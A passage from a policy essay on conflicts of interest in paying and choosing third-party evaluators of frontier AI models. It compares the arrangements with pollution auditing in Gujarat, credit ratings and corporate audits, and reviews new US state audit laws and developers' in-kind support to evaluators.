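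Developers can also arrange payment quickly. Amodei published his pledge on 12 September and Anthropic announced the Accenture deal six days later, whereas Illinois won't require audits until 2028. Waiting for a public fund could mean testing several generations of models with only the money nonprofits can raise. METR's fundraising shows that donors can sometimes move quickly too, but they have no obligation to keep giving.

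Free assessments also raise a question of fairness, because when METR assesses OpenAI's models without charge, METR's donors pay to check a commercial product. Companies usually pay for the safety testing of what they sell. A developer that had to pay for every assessment would also have some reason to consider the cost when deciding what to build.

This last argument is strong, but it supports making developers pay for evaluation, which doesn't require letting them hire their own evaluators. Birch, the imaginary evaluator chosen by a public body, also gets its fee from the developer. The arguments from scale and speed favour direct contracts, at least until someone sets up a body to collect and distribute the money. Anthropic's choice is therefore defensible as a temporary measure, but it may become hard to replace once Accenture has built a large business on it and other developers have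 copied it.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter about embedded evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) doesn't ask evaluators to refuse developers' money. It asks for the following conditions on money and business ties:

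- Frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
- It should accept no payment or other reward that is contingent on its findings.
- It should have funding arrangements that give it confidence that it will remain funded after an unflattering report.

The letter also calls for full editorial control, as much access as highly privileged employees have, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and direct communication with the developer's board. Developers could remove material from reports only temporarily and only to protect a short list of interests, such as security and customers' privacy.

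The Forum's AEF-1 standard relies heavily on disclosure. It requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers, for example, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

The ban on contingent payment would stop the crudest abuse, a bonus for a clean report. OpenAI and SecureBio say they already follow such a rule, so the ban may change little. The condition on other business would have a larger effect. Accenture would probably fail it because of its large deployment of Claude Code, although the letter doesn't define "significant". This condition would also keep most large consulting firms out of the market and leave more of the work to specialist evaluators. Several leaders of these specialist organizations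 signed the letter. They may be right about the conflict of interest, but their organizations stand to gain work from the condition.

Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 prohibits the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly prohibit a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't rule out the assessment. There is no public sign that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The letter is broader and covers ownership by any frontier developer, but it isn't clear whether a minority stake counts as ownership.

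Neither document deals well with job offers. Bak-Coleman cites METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR seems to have disclosed the talks itself, but the answer to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment was still "No". A large salary can influence an individual even if their organisation takes no money from developers. Scientific journals partly address this problem by asking about the recent past as well as the present. *PNAS*, for instance, considers competing interests from the previous 48 months. The Forum could easily add a similar question, along with one about pending offers.

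Alder's hope of renewal is harder to remove. The letter's condition on continued funding addresses it directly but doesn't specify a mechanism. A contract covering the next five models, with no right to cancel, would protect Alder's income for a while, but the incentive would return as the fifth assessment approached. Money from someone other than the developer would protect Alder for longer, but Alder would still need the developer to grant access to the sixth model. Bak-Coleman similarly criticizes AEF-1, saying it can't address the use of future access to influence a current evaluation.

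A developer could also satisfy the letter by agreeing to a narrow question and providing everything needed to answer it, because the letter calls for privileged access only for the purposes of the evaluation. However, it also calls for several evaluators across a range of priority risks, which would make large gaps easier to notice.

Both documents leave the developer free to choose its evaluators, so they change almost nothing about selection. The letter's protection against retaliation might help an evaluator that is dropped right after a critical report, but the developer could easily give another reason, such as cost or wanting a new perspective.

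## What have other industries learned from letting the inspected firm pay?

Polluting factories, bond issuers and listed companies have hired and paid their own inspectors for decades, and researchers have studied how those inspectors behave. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where economists changed the auditing rules for half the factories in a study and then checked the auditors' measurements.

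### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to get a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants chose their own auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors often can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

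Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They picked 233 plants at random for the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
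- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

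Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-measured some plants that were still under the old rules. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particulates, the fine soot and dust from a plant's boilers, but the colleges found 59% over it. When auditors made up a reading, they apparently preferred one that was legal but unremarkable. They had put 73% of the plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level, where the colleges found only 19%.

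Across all the pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. The drop doesn't seem to be due to auditors who were already more honest signing up for the new scheme. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules.

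About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the four economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants raised the comparison group's average. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

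Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed the behaviour of the plants that were likely to face these penalties.

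#### Choosing and paying

The trial can't show whether having someone else pay auditors is enough to make them honest, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and their sample was too small to test each part separately. They also argue that each part depends on the others. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. Auditors known for leniency would still win business if they weren't randomly assigned. And a randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring will probably not measure.

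The evidence on the separate parts of the new rules is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under these rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to earn a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But other things may have changed between the two years. There are also tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after their work was re-checked.

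Gujarat later adopted the reform statewide in a form that more clearly separates choosing the auditor from paying for the audit. According to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random since 2015, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the match, and plants pay a fixed cost for the audit. 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the trial, adds that auditors get a predetermined fee and that academic auditors re-check their work. The state evidently thought that a plant could safely pay for an audit as long as it couldn't choose the auditor or bargain over the fee. That seems plausible, but the trial that produced the 80% figure didn't test it, because the plants in the trial didn't pay.

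The idea has since spread, at least on paper. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that India's new national rules provide for random assignment of environmental auditors. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that the rules leave gaps in transparency and jurisdiction that could undermine auditors' credibility.

Italy offers cleaner evidence on the choice of auditor. Until 2011, Italian mayors could choose the auditors who checked their town's finances. A reform replaced this with random assignment, but each town switched only when its current auditor's term expired. This let researchers compare towns that had switched with towns that hadn't yet (Accounting Today, *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*). *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that towns with randomly assigned auditors ran better budget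 surpluses and repaid more debt, and that the improvement lasted. The effect was larger where auditors had been most at risk of capture (serving the mayor they were supposed to check).

The effect also grew with the auditor's expertise. Vannutelli suggests that an auditor with ties to the town may be biased but also better informed. Random assignment therefore works best if every auditor in the pool is competent.

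### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Investors originally paid for ratings by subscription. In the early 1970s, the main agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, an arrangement called issuer-pays. Moody's switched first, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For the four years in between, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P for ratings of the same bonds.

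*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's on average. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the change.

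The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if S&P had moved one bond in five up a full category. That lowered the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in 1974. Such a small bias would be very hard to detect in any single rating. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if the agency was trying to please its customers.

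Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) examined the same period and found that issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to investor-paid ones. Bonsall attributes this to companies being more willing to share private information with an agency they had a contract with. S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low for companies that had good news they wouldn't tell an outsider.

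Bonsall's explanation could account for part of the pattern that Jiang and colleagues attribute to conflicts of interest. A company with more to gain from a better rating has more reason to share good news but less reason to share bad news, so a closer relationship could make ratings both more informative and more favourable. Together, the two studies suggest that issuer payment gave the agencies better information and a reason to be generous. Whether the better information justifies that incentive depends on how strong the incentive becomes, and in the 1970s it was fairly modest.

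#### Rating shopping before 2008

Rating agencies had a much stronger incentive to be lenient in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks packaged thousands of mortgages into securities and needed top ratings to sell them. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies, hear roughly how each would rate it, and hire only the ones whose ratings it liked, a practice called rating shopping. An agency that was too strict lost most of its fee.

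Rating shopping inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose a security doesn't deserve the top rating, and each of three agencies has a 30% chance of giving it one by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one agency makes the mistake is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The bank hires an agency that made the mistake, and investors never see the other two ratings. Real agencies used similar data and methods, so their mistakes would have overlapped and the chance would have risen by less.

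There is also evidence that the agencies weren't merely making honest mistakes, because some people at one agency had a more accurate view than the one it gave investors. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of that agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, a complex type of security often built from mortgage debt. The team that monitored existing ratings judged these securities more accurately than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades.

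In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement that required issuers to pay rating agencies upfront, so an agency would be paid for its review even if the issuer didn't like the result. The issuer could still choose which agency to approach next time, as an AI developer could choose its next tester under a ban on contingent payment.

*Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* argues that issuer payment was not why S&P was slow to downgrade subprime mortgage securities. Banks issued very few new ones after June 2007, so S&P had little new business to win by keeping its old ratings high. The argument is fair for the downgrades, but it doesn't apply to the original ratings, which the agencies gave while business was booming.

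#### Ratings that investors pay for

Having investors pay for ratings again, instead of issuers, would still leave conflicts of interest. An investor who already owns a bond wants its rating to stay high, and some investors want high ratings on risky bonds because regulations limit which bonds they may hold.

*Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research which found that investor-paid ratings were probably biased towards what clients wanted, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors who could check the ratings. Both studies show that changing the payer can replace one conflict of interest with another, though neither shows that investor-paid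 ratings are as biased as issuer-paid ones.

### Company auditing

Listed companies pay accounting firms to check their financial statements, and the best-known failure of this system is Enron. The American energy company used complicated partnerships to hide its debts, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, such as consulting.

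These fees were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole could easily have afforded to lose Enron, but the Houston office and the partner in charge of the account could not. An organisation's size is therefore a poor guide to its independence if the people who do the work depend on one client. The same concern applies to Accenture's evaluation staff at Faculty. Accenture began as Andersen's consulting business, though it had separated from Andersen before Enron collapsed.

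Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. It also required a committee of independent board members, rather than managers, to hire a company's auditors, and created the PCAOB to oversee auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. Companies still pay their auditors, and the audit committee can keep the same firm for decades.

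#### Do larger fees make auditors more lenient?

The evidence that large fees corrupted auditors in general is weak, although many people assumed after Enron that they had. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial distress. An auditor who doubts that such a company will survive the next year is supposed to say so in a going-concern opinion, which can frighten lenders and make the company's problems worse. An auditor who wanted to protect a lucrative client would therefore hesitate to issue one.

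The study found no significant link between an auditor's willingness to issue the warning and the consulting fees, audit fees or total fees that the company paid. DeFond and his co-authors suggest that auditors feared lawsuits and damage to their reputation more than losing a client. But Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies which paid their auditors more for services other than auditing were more likely to show signs of manipulated earnings, although later researchers disputed this result.

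The going-concern study is good evidence that larger fees didn't keep auditors from issuing warnings in these cases, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of having the client pay at all, because every company in the sample paid its auditor. If all auditors were slightly lenient because their clients had hired them, comparing large and small fees wouldn't reveal it. The change at S&P is more informative on this point because the payer changed.

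Going-concern opinions are also an unusually favourable case. If a company goes bankrupt a few months after a clean audit, everyone can see that the auditor gave no warning, and the people who lost money have a reason to sue. Auditors may therefore be much more careful about these warnings than about debatable accounting choices that nobody will ever examine.

### Reputation and liability

Even when a company pays its own auditor, it has a reason to hire a trustworthy one and pay it well, because investors will lend at lower rates if they trust the auditor. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But most plants there only needed a report that satisfied the regulator, so a reputation for leniency was probably more useful to an auditor.

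Reputation also disciplines a firm slowly, because the firm still looks trustworthy for a while after it stops deserving trust. Moody's employees testified to Congress that the company's culture changed after it began to sell shares to the public, and that managers pursued revenue and market share at the expense of its reputation. Managers who expect to leave within a few years may find this profitable.

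Liability can add to the pressure if someone discovers the error and can prove who was at fault. The US Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, alleging that the agency had inflated ratings to protect its market share and profits. S&P settled for $1.5 billion in 2015, about eight years after the financial crisis began, and stayed in business. Andersen's punishment was far harsher. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction of justice in 2002 after its staff destroyed Enron documents, and it stopped auditing public companies that year. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

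Andersen's collapse surely frightened other auditors, but it also left the market with four large firms instead of five. Regulators may hesitate to destroy another, which weakens the threat to the remaining firms. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in a concentrated market have better incentives because each has a more valuable reputation to protect. They add that recent American history shows these incentives aren't enough without regulatory oversight.

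### What carries over to AI testing

The evidence on who chooses the inspector probably applies best to AI testing. In Gujarat, Italy and the mortgage market, inspectors had a reason to be lenient when the inspected party could replace them, and AI developers can currently choose their evaluators similarly. A developer could also imitate rating shopping by asking several evaluators for preliminary results and citing only the most favourable one in its system card. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent this. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

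#### Few clients and few evaluators

There are few frontier developers, so each is likely to account for a large share of an evaluator's paid work. The rating studies suggest that this may lead evaluators to favor the developers who pay them. Jiang and colleagues found inflated ratings only where the fees or the issuer's incentives were larger. Strobl and Xia, in another study that Duflo and colleagues cite, found a wider gap between issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

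Random assignment would be harder too. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all measure the same pollutants. An AI evaluator that specialises in biology can't easily replace one that specialises in hacking, and choosing at random between two qualified evaluators doesn't make either much more independent of the developer. New evaluators would also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work, as in financial auditing. Longer assignments seem sensible for embedded evaluators as well.

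#### Unsettled standards

The Gujarat re-checks worked because pollution is fairly easy to measure twice. The colleges used the same methods as the auditors, at the same places, and compared the readings with a fixed legal limit. Two competent AI evaluators might choose different tasks, token limits and prompts, then disagree about what the results mean. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the bodies that would set standards, accredit evaluators and settle disputes are only starting to form. They also argue that a finding about one version of a model shouldn't automatically apply to the next. A re-check would therefore need the same version, which the developer would have to keep available.

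Accuracy pay could do harm if a second team judges the first and both know that disagreement costs money, because the first team then has a reason to run whatever tests it expects the second to run. It might ignore an unusual sign of danger that only a more original test would confirm. Accuracy pay makes more sense for narrow questions that a second team can answer by repeating the work, such as how often a model completes a particular simulated attack.

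#### Errors that may not show for years

A missed bankruptcy usually becomes obvious within a year or so, but a missed dangerous capability may never come to light, because safeguards might hold, nobody might try to misuse the model, or investigators might be unable to trace an attack back to it. The tester would then face little risk of losing its reputation or being held liable.

Alder, the imaginary evaluator, would lose $200,000 in expected income by confirming a problem. If there were a 5% chance that someone would trace a disaster to Alder's silence, the penalty would have to exceed $4 million to outweigh that loss. An evaluator with eight staff could go bankrupt long before it paid that much. Accenture could pay it, so the threat of a lawsuit might restrain a large evaluator more than a small one, provided that courts held evaluators responsible.

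Re-checks can replace some of this distant threat with a nearer one. If Alder faced a 20% chance of a re-check, as auditors did in Gujarat, and the re-check was certain to expose its silence, a penalty of just over $1 million, about the value of two of its $500,000 contracts, would be enough. A real re-check would miss some problems, so the penalty would have to be larger, but Alder would learn the result in weeks and the same managers would bear the consequences.

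Duflo and colleagues measured the effects over only two years, and they warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors, so the re-checkers need oversight too. Gujarat reduced this risk by using colleges that would never audit the same plants themselves. The few people in AI testing often know each other and may compete for the same contracts, so a government institute might have to do the re-checking.

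An honest report also has little effect unless someone acts on it. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator could, and sometimes did, cut off their electricity. A frontier developer that has only signed a voluntary accord faces no comparable penalty, so better incentives for its evaluator could produce a more accurate report without making the developer's models any safer.

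## Do the new audit laws change who pays?

The new audit laws mostly don't change who pays. Illinois and California both passed laws on outside audits of AI in 2026, and both let the developer choose and pay the auditor. The laws add rules against conflicts of interest. Illinois also makes the audit compulsory, and California's law lets the state exclude bad auditors.

### Illinois

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines such a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks.

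A developer may pay its auditor but may not make payment depend on the results, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither may hold a financial interest in the other. That rule would keep Goodfire from auditing Anthropic if Anthropic still owns its stake in Goodfire. It is less clear whether Goodfire could audit OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor.

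Under the law, the auditor checks a framework that the developer writes. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists topics the framework must address, including risk assessment, cybersecurity and third-party evaluations, but the developer could still make vague commitments that are easy to keep. An auditor might confirm that the developer followed its framework without learning whether the developer's newest model can break into a company's network.

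Illinois law does set some terms that a private contract would otherwise settle. According to LegiScan's summary, it includes rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results. OpenAI's evaluators had to negotiate these terms with OpenAI.

### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs), bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a compulsory registry for AI auditors. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes.

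#### SB 813

The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set its criteria for IVOs. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but not on terms that depend on the results. The IVO must have no "operational or management dependence" on that company. That phrase doesn't cover financial dependence, though an IVO must keep financial relationships from affecting its judgement. A small evaluator might therefore earn most of its income from one developer and still qualify, unless the agency adds a stricter test.

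IVOs will have to report each year any changes in their funding that affect their independence. This should help the agency notice when an IVO is becoming dependent on one client.

Nobody has to hire an IVO. The statute doesn't specify who selects one, how long it serves or whether its findings are published, so the developer can settle these terms in the contract.

A developer might still want an IVO's report for use in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Earlier drafts would have given audits much more legal weight. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that one would have made certification a defence to liability, and a later one would have created a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Either would have made a favourable report far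 more valuable and given developers more reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Dropping these provisions was probably good for evaluators' incentives, but it also gave developers less reason to hire an IVO.

#### AB 1405

From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California. The term means an audit that a company needs to comply with state law and that examines internal controls, processes or systems. A dangerous capability assessment that no state law requires would probably not count.

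According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not take a job if it has an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. "Reasonable compensation" for the audit doesn't count by itself, but other business with the client might. Auditors also can't assess their own work, so a company that helped build a developer's monitoring system couldn't later audit that system.

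The law deals better with job offers than the AEF-1 standard does, because it bars anyone working on an audit from negotiating for a job with the client. But the ban ends with the audit, so someone could accept an offer the next day. An earlier version of the law would have stopped auditors from joining a client for 12 months afterwards. The enacted law does have a 12-month rule for people who move from the client to the auditor, if they had worked on the subject of the audit.

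Licensed accounting firms can follow their own profession's standards instead of these rules. Their regulator, the California Board of Accountancy, would also investigate complaints against them.

AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company it audited. The report must list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in the auditor's access. That information would be very useful to outsiders, but AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state.

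Auditors will pay registration fees to cover the cost of running the scheme. A state agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *AB 1405*. Split equally among 40 auditors, that would be $125,000 to $250,000 each. Assuming a payroll of $300,000 per employee, the fee would equal 5% to 10% of payroll for an evaluator with eight staff, but less than 2% for one with 50. The registry covers auditors of all kinds of AI, so many more than 40 may share the cost. If they don't, a flat fee could easily drive out small evaluators.

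Earlier drafts of SB 813 let the state charge IVOs fees for designating and overseeing them, but the enacted law includes neither these fees nor any funding from the legislature. The agency will have to pay for this work from elsewhere in its budget.

### Other measures

Connecticut passed a law creating a pilot scheme in May 2026. Kalkar and colleagues report that the state can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards it sets. Companies take part voluntarily and may get "evidentiary support" in civil cases if they pass. It isn't clear who pays the IVOs.

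Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER AI Act in Congress in July 2026. It would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce. Kalkar and colleagues' comparison of the American measures covers who would license the evaluators under this bill, but not who would pay them or assign them to developers. Those two arrangements will affect evaluators' incentives more than the frequency of assessments will.

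A June discussion draft from the same two representatives also proposed assessments twice a year, and would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This immunity might encourage small evaluators to enter the market, since losing one large lawsuit could bankrupt them. But it would also remove one of the few penalties for careless work that don't depend on the developer or the regulator.

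The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves developers to appoint their own evaluators. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal while there are so few evaluators.

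The table compares the American measures. "Silent" means that the text of the law has no rule on the point.

| Measure | Who pays | Who chooses | Who controls scope and publication | What stops a developer replacing a strict evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Law sets the subject and rules for publication; developer writes the framework | Unclear |
| California SB 813 | Developer may pay, at market rates | Silent, so the developer | Silent, so the contract decides | Silent |
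| California AB 1405 | Developer may pay "reasonable compensation" | Silent, so the developer | Report must state its scope and limits; silent on publication | Silent |
| Connecticut pilot | Unclear | State approves up to five IVOs; company presumably picks one | State sets the risk standards; publication unclear | Unclear |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Unclear | Commerce Department licenses IVOs; assignment unclear | Catastrophic risks; publication unclear | Unclear |

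### How a mandate changes incentives

At present, a developer that dislikes strict evaluators can stop inviting evaluators altogether. From 2028, the Illinois law will require every large developer to hire one, which will let evaluators recruit staff and prepare in advance. If six developers each needed a $500,000 audit every year, they would spend $3 million a year in total, or $6 million if they needed one every six months.

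Guaranteed demand for audits can make it easier for an evaluator to be strict. Alder, the imaginary evaluator that expected to lose $200,000 by confirming a problem, had no other potential client. If every developer had to hire an evaluator, Alder might have a 50% chance of replacing the lost contract, which would halve its expected loss to $100,000. This only works if other developers are willing to hire an evaluator that has just embarrassed a competitor. If they all avoid Alder, it could lose more than $200,000.

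A shortage of evaluators would protect Alder better. If six developers needed audits and the available evaluators could carry out only six, a developer that dropped Alder would struggle to find anyone else. The field may be short-staffed enough for this to happen in the first years of a mandate. But Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that he expects an "influx of capital", and new evaluators would give developers more choice.

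Mandates may also bring in the developers most likely to look for a lenient evaluator. A developer that volunteers for an audit may hope to find problems it has missed, and a lenient evaluator is little help with that. A developer that only wants to satisfy the law has a reason to look for the cheapest and mildest report that qualifies, as most plants in Gujarat seem to have done.

### Licensing as a check on leniency

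Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. Fathom proposed the IVO model and helped draft the FRONTIER bill, so he is an advocate for licensing, but his argument is good because an evaluator that can lose its licence for leniency risks losing all its clients if it goes easy on one.

Suppose Alder has four clients that each pay $500,000 a year. If it lost its licence and needed three years to rebuild its business, the loss would cost it $6 million. Alder still expects to gain $200,000 by ignoring the faint sign of danger, so the threat outweighs the gain if ignoring the sign carries more than a 3.3% chance of losing the licence. A regulator would just reach that figure if it re-checked 20% of reports, caught half of the lenient ones it re-checked and revoked the licence in a third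 of those cases.

The same calculation gives a much weaker result for California's IVO designation, because developers can hire evaluators without it. If losing the designation cost Alder only a tenth of its business, the chance of losing it would have to exceed 33%.

#### Catching lenient evaluators

SB 813 requires the agency to consider grounds for suspending or ending a designation, including misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's objectivity. These grounds are broad enough to cover an IVO that deliberately overlooks problems. But the statute leaves the procedures to the agency and doesn't require it to re-check any reports.

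Enforcement of AB 1405 relies on complaints. The agency may investigate when someone reports a violation, and can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. But a developer that has received a mild report has no reason to complain, and outsiders may never see the report. The auditor's employees are the most likely to know about a violation, and the law protects them from retaliation for reporting it. The developer's employees can also file complaints, but they might be more willing to report a strict auditor than a lenient one.

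Kalkar and colleagues propose a more active system. The body that designates IVOs would review a random sample of assessments, the most consequential ones, and any that attract credible complaints. An evaluator that had drawn unsupported conclusions would have to repeat the analysis or do more testing at its own expense, and after serious or repeated failures it would temporarily receive no new assignments. A regulator could use these smaller penalties more readily than it could revoke an IVO's approval. For example, if Connecticut approved five IVOs and only one had expertise in biology, the state would probably hesitate to remove it.

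#### Honest but lenient evaluators

Even a good system of re-checks would have trouble with an evaluator that is lenient in good faith. The regulator can punish an evaluator for inventing a result much more easily than for needing a little more evidence than others before raising a concern.

Comparing evaluators' records might help. An evaluator that raises a serious concern in 60% of assessments would have about a 3% chance of raising none in four assessments, while one that does so in 20% would have a 41% chance. Four clean reports in a row would therefore look suspicious, but the evaluator might have tested four safe models. With so few developers, the regulator would wait a long time for enough reports to tell the difference.

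Licensing also doesn't prevent a company from shopping among licensed evaluators, as banks did among rating agencies before 2008. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the government had designated those agencies. This is strong evidence that official approval isn't enough by itself, though a stricter system with regular re-checks might still work.

The larger weakness is that licensing deters leniency without protecting strict evaluators. If Alder did excellent work and the developer replaced it with another licensed evaluator the following year, neither of them would have broken the California laws. A regulator could discourage this fairly easily by requiring the developer to explain the change and letting Alder respond. Kalkar and colleagues go further and propose that developers pay into a pooled fund whose administrator would choose the evaluators.

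## Does free access to models make an evaluator dependent?

Free access makes an evaluator dependent, mostly because only the developer can provide a model it hasn't released. Getting usage for free matters less, at least to a large evaluator. METR refuses AI companies' money and could probably afford to buy the usage it now gets for free, though an evaluator with eight staff might not be able to.

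### What developers give

Developers give evaluators a good deal of in-kind (non-monetary) support. METR says it uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering, so the tokens also support its everyday work. METR's *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among those supplying access and tokens, and states that METR "does not accept compensation" for assessing risks. For its assessment of four developers, METR also got access to their most capable internal models.

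In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

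OpenAI's embedded assessors get similar help, though less of it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with engineers. Each assessor gets only what OpenAI thinks its evaluation needs.

The equipment is worth little compared with salaries. Six laptops at $3,000 each and six desks at $1,000 a month would cost $90,000 in the first year, while METR's six employees, at $300,000 each, would cost $1.8 million, or 20 times as much. The laptops may matter more as a means of control, because a company can usually monitor and lock the computers it owns. It is unclear whether Anthropic has agreed not to look at what METR does on them.

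Staff time is also cheap for a developer. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about its risk report and shared a draft of an internal review. If 24 answers took half a working day each, they would have cost Anthropic about $14,400 at the same salary, but METR couldn't have bought them from anyone else.

### What free tokens are worth

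Evaluators don't appear to publish the value of the tokens they use for free, but a theft from METR gives some indication of it. In a security update, METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 an attacker stole one of its API keys, the credentials that let software use a model. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that an unnamed developer had given METR for free.

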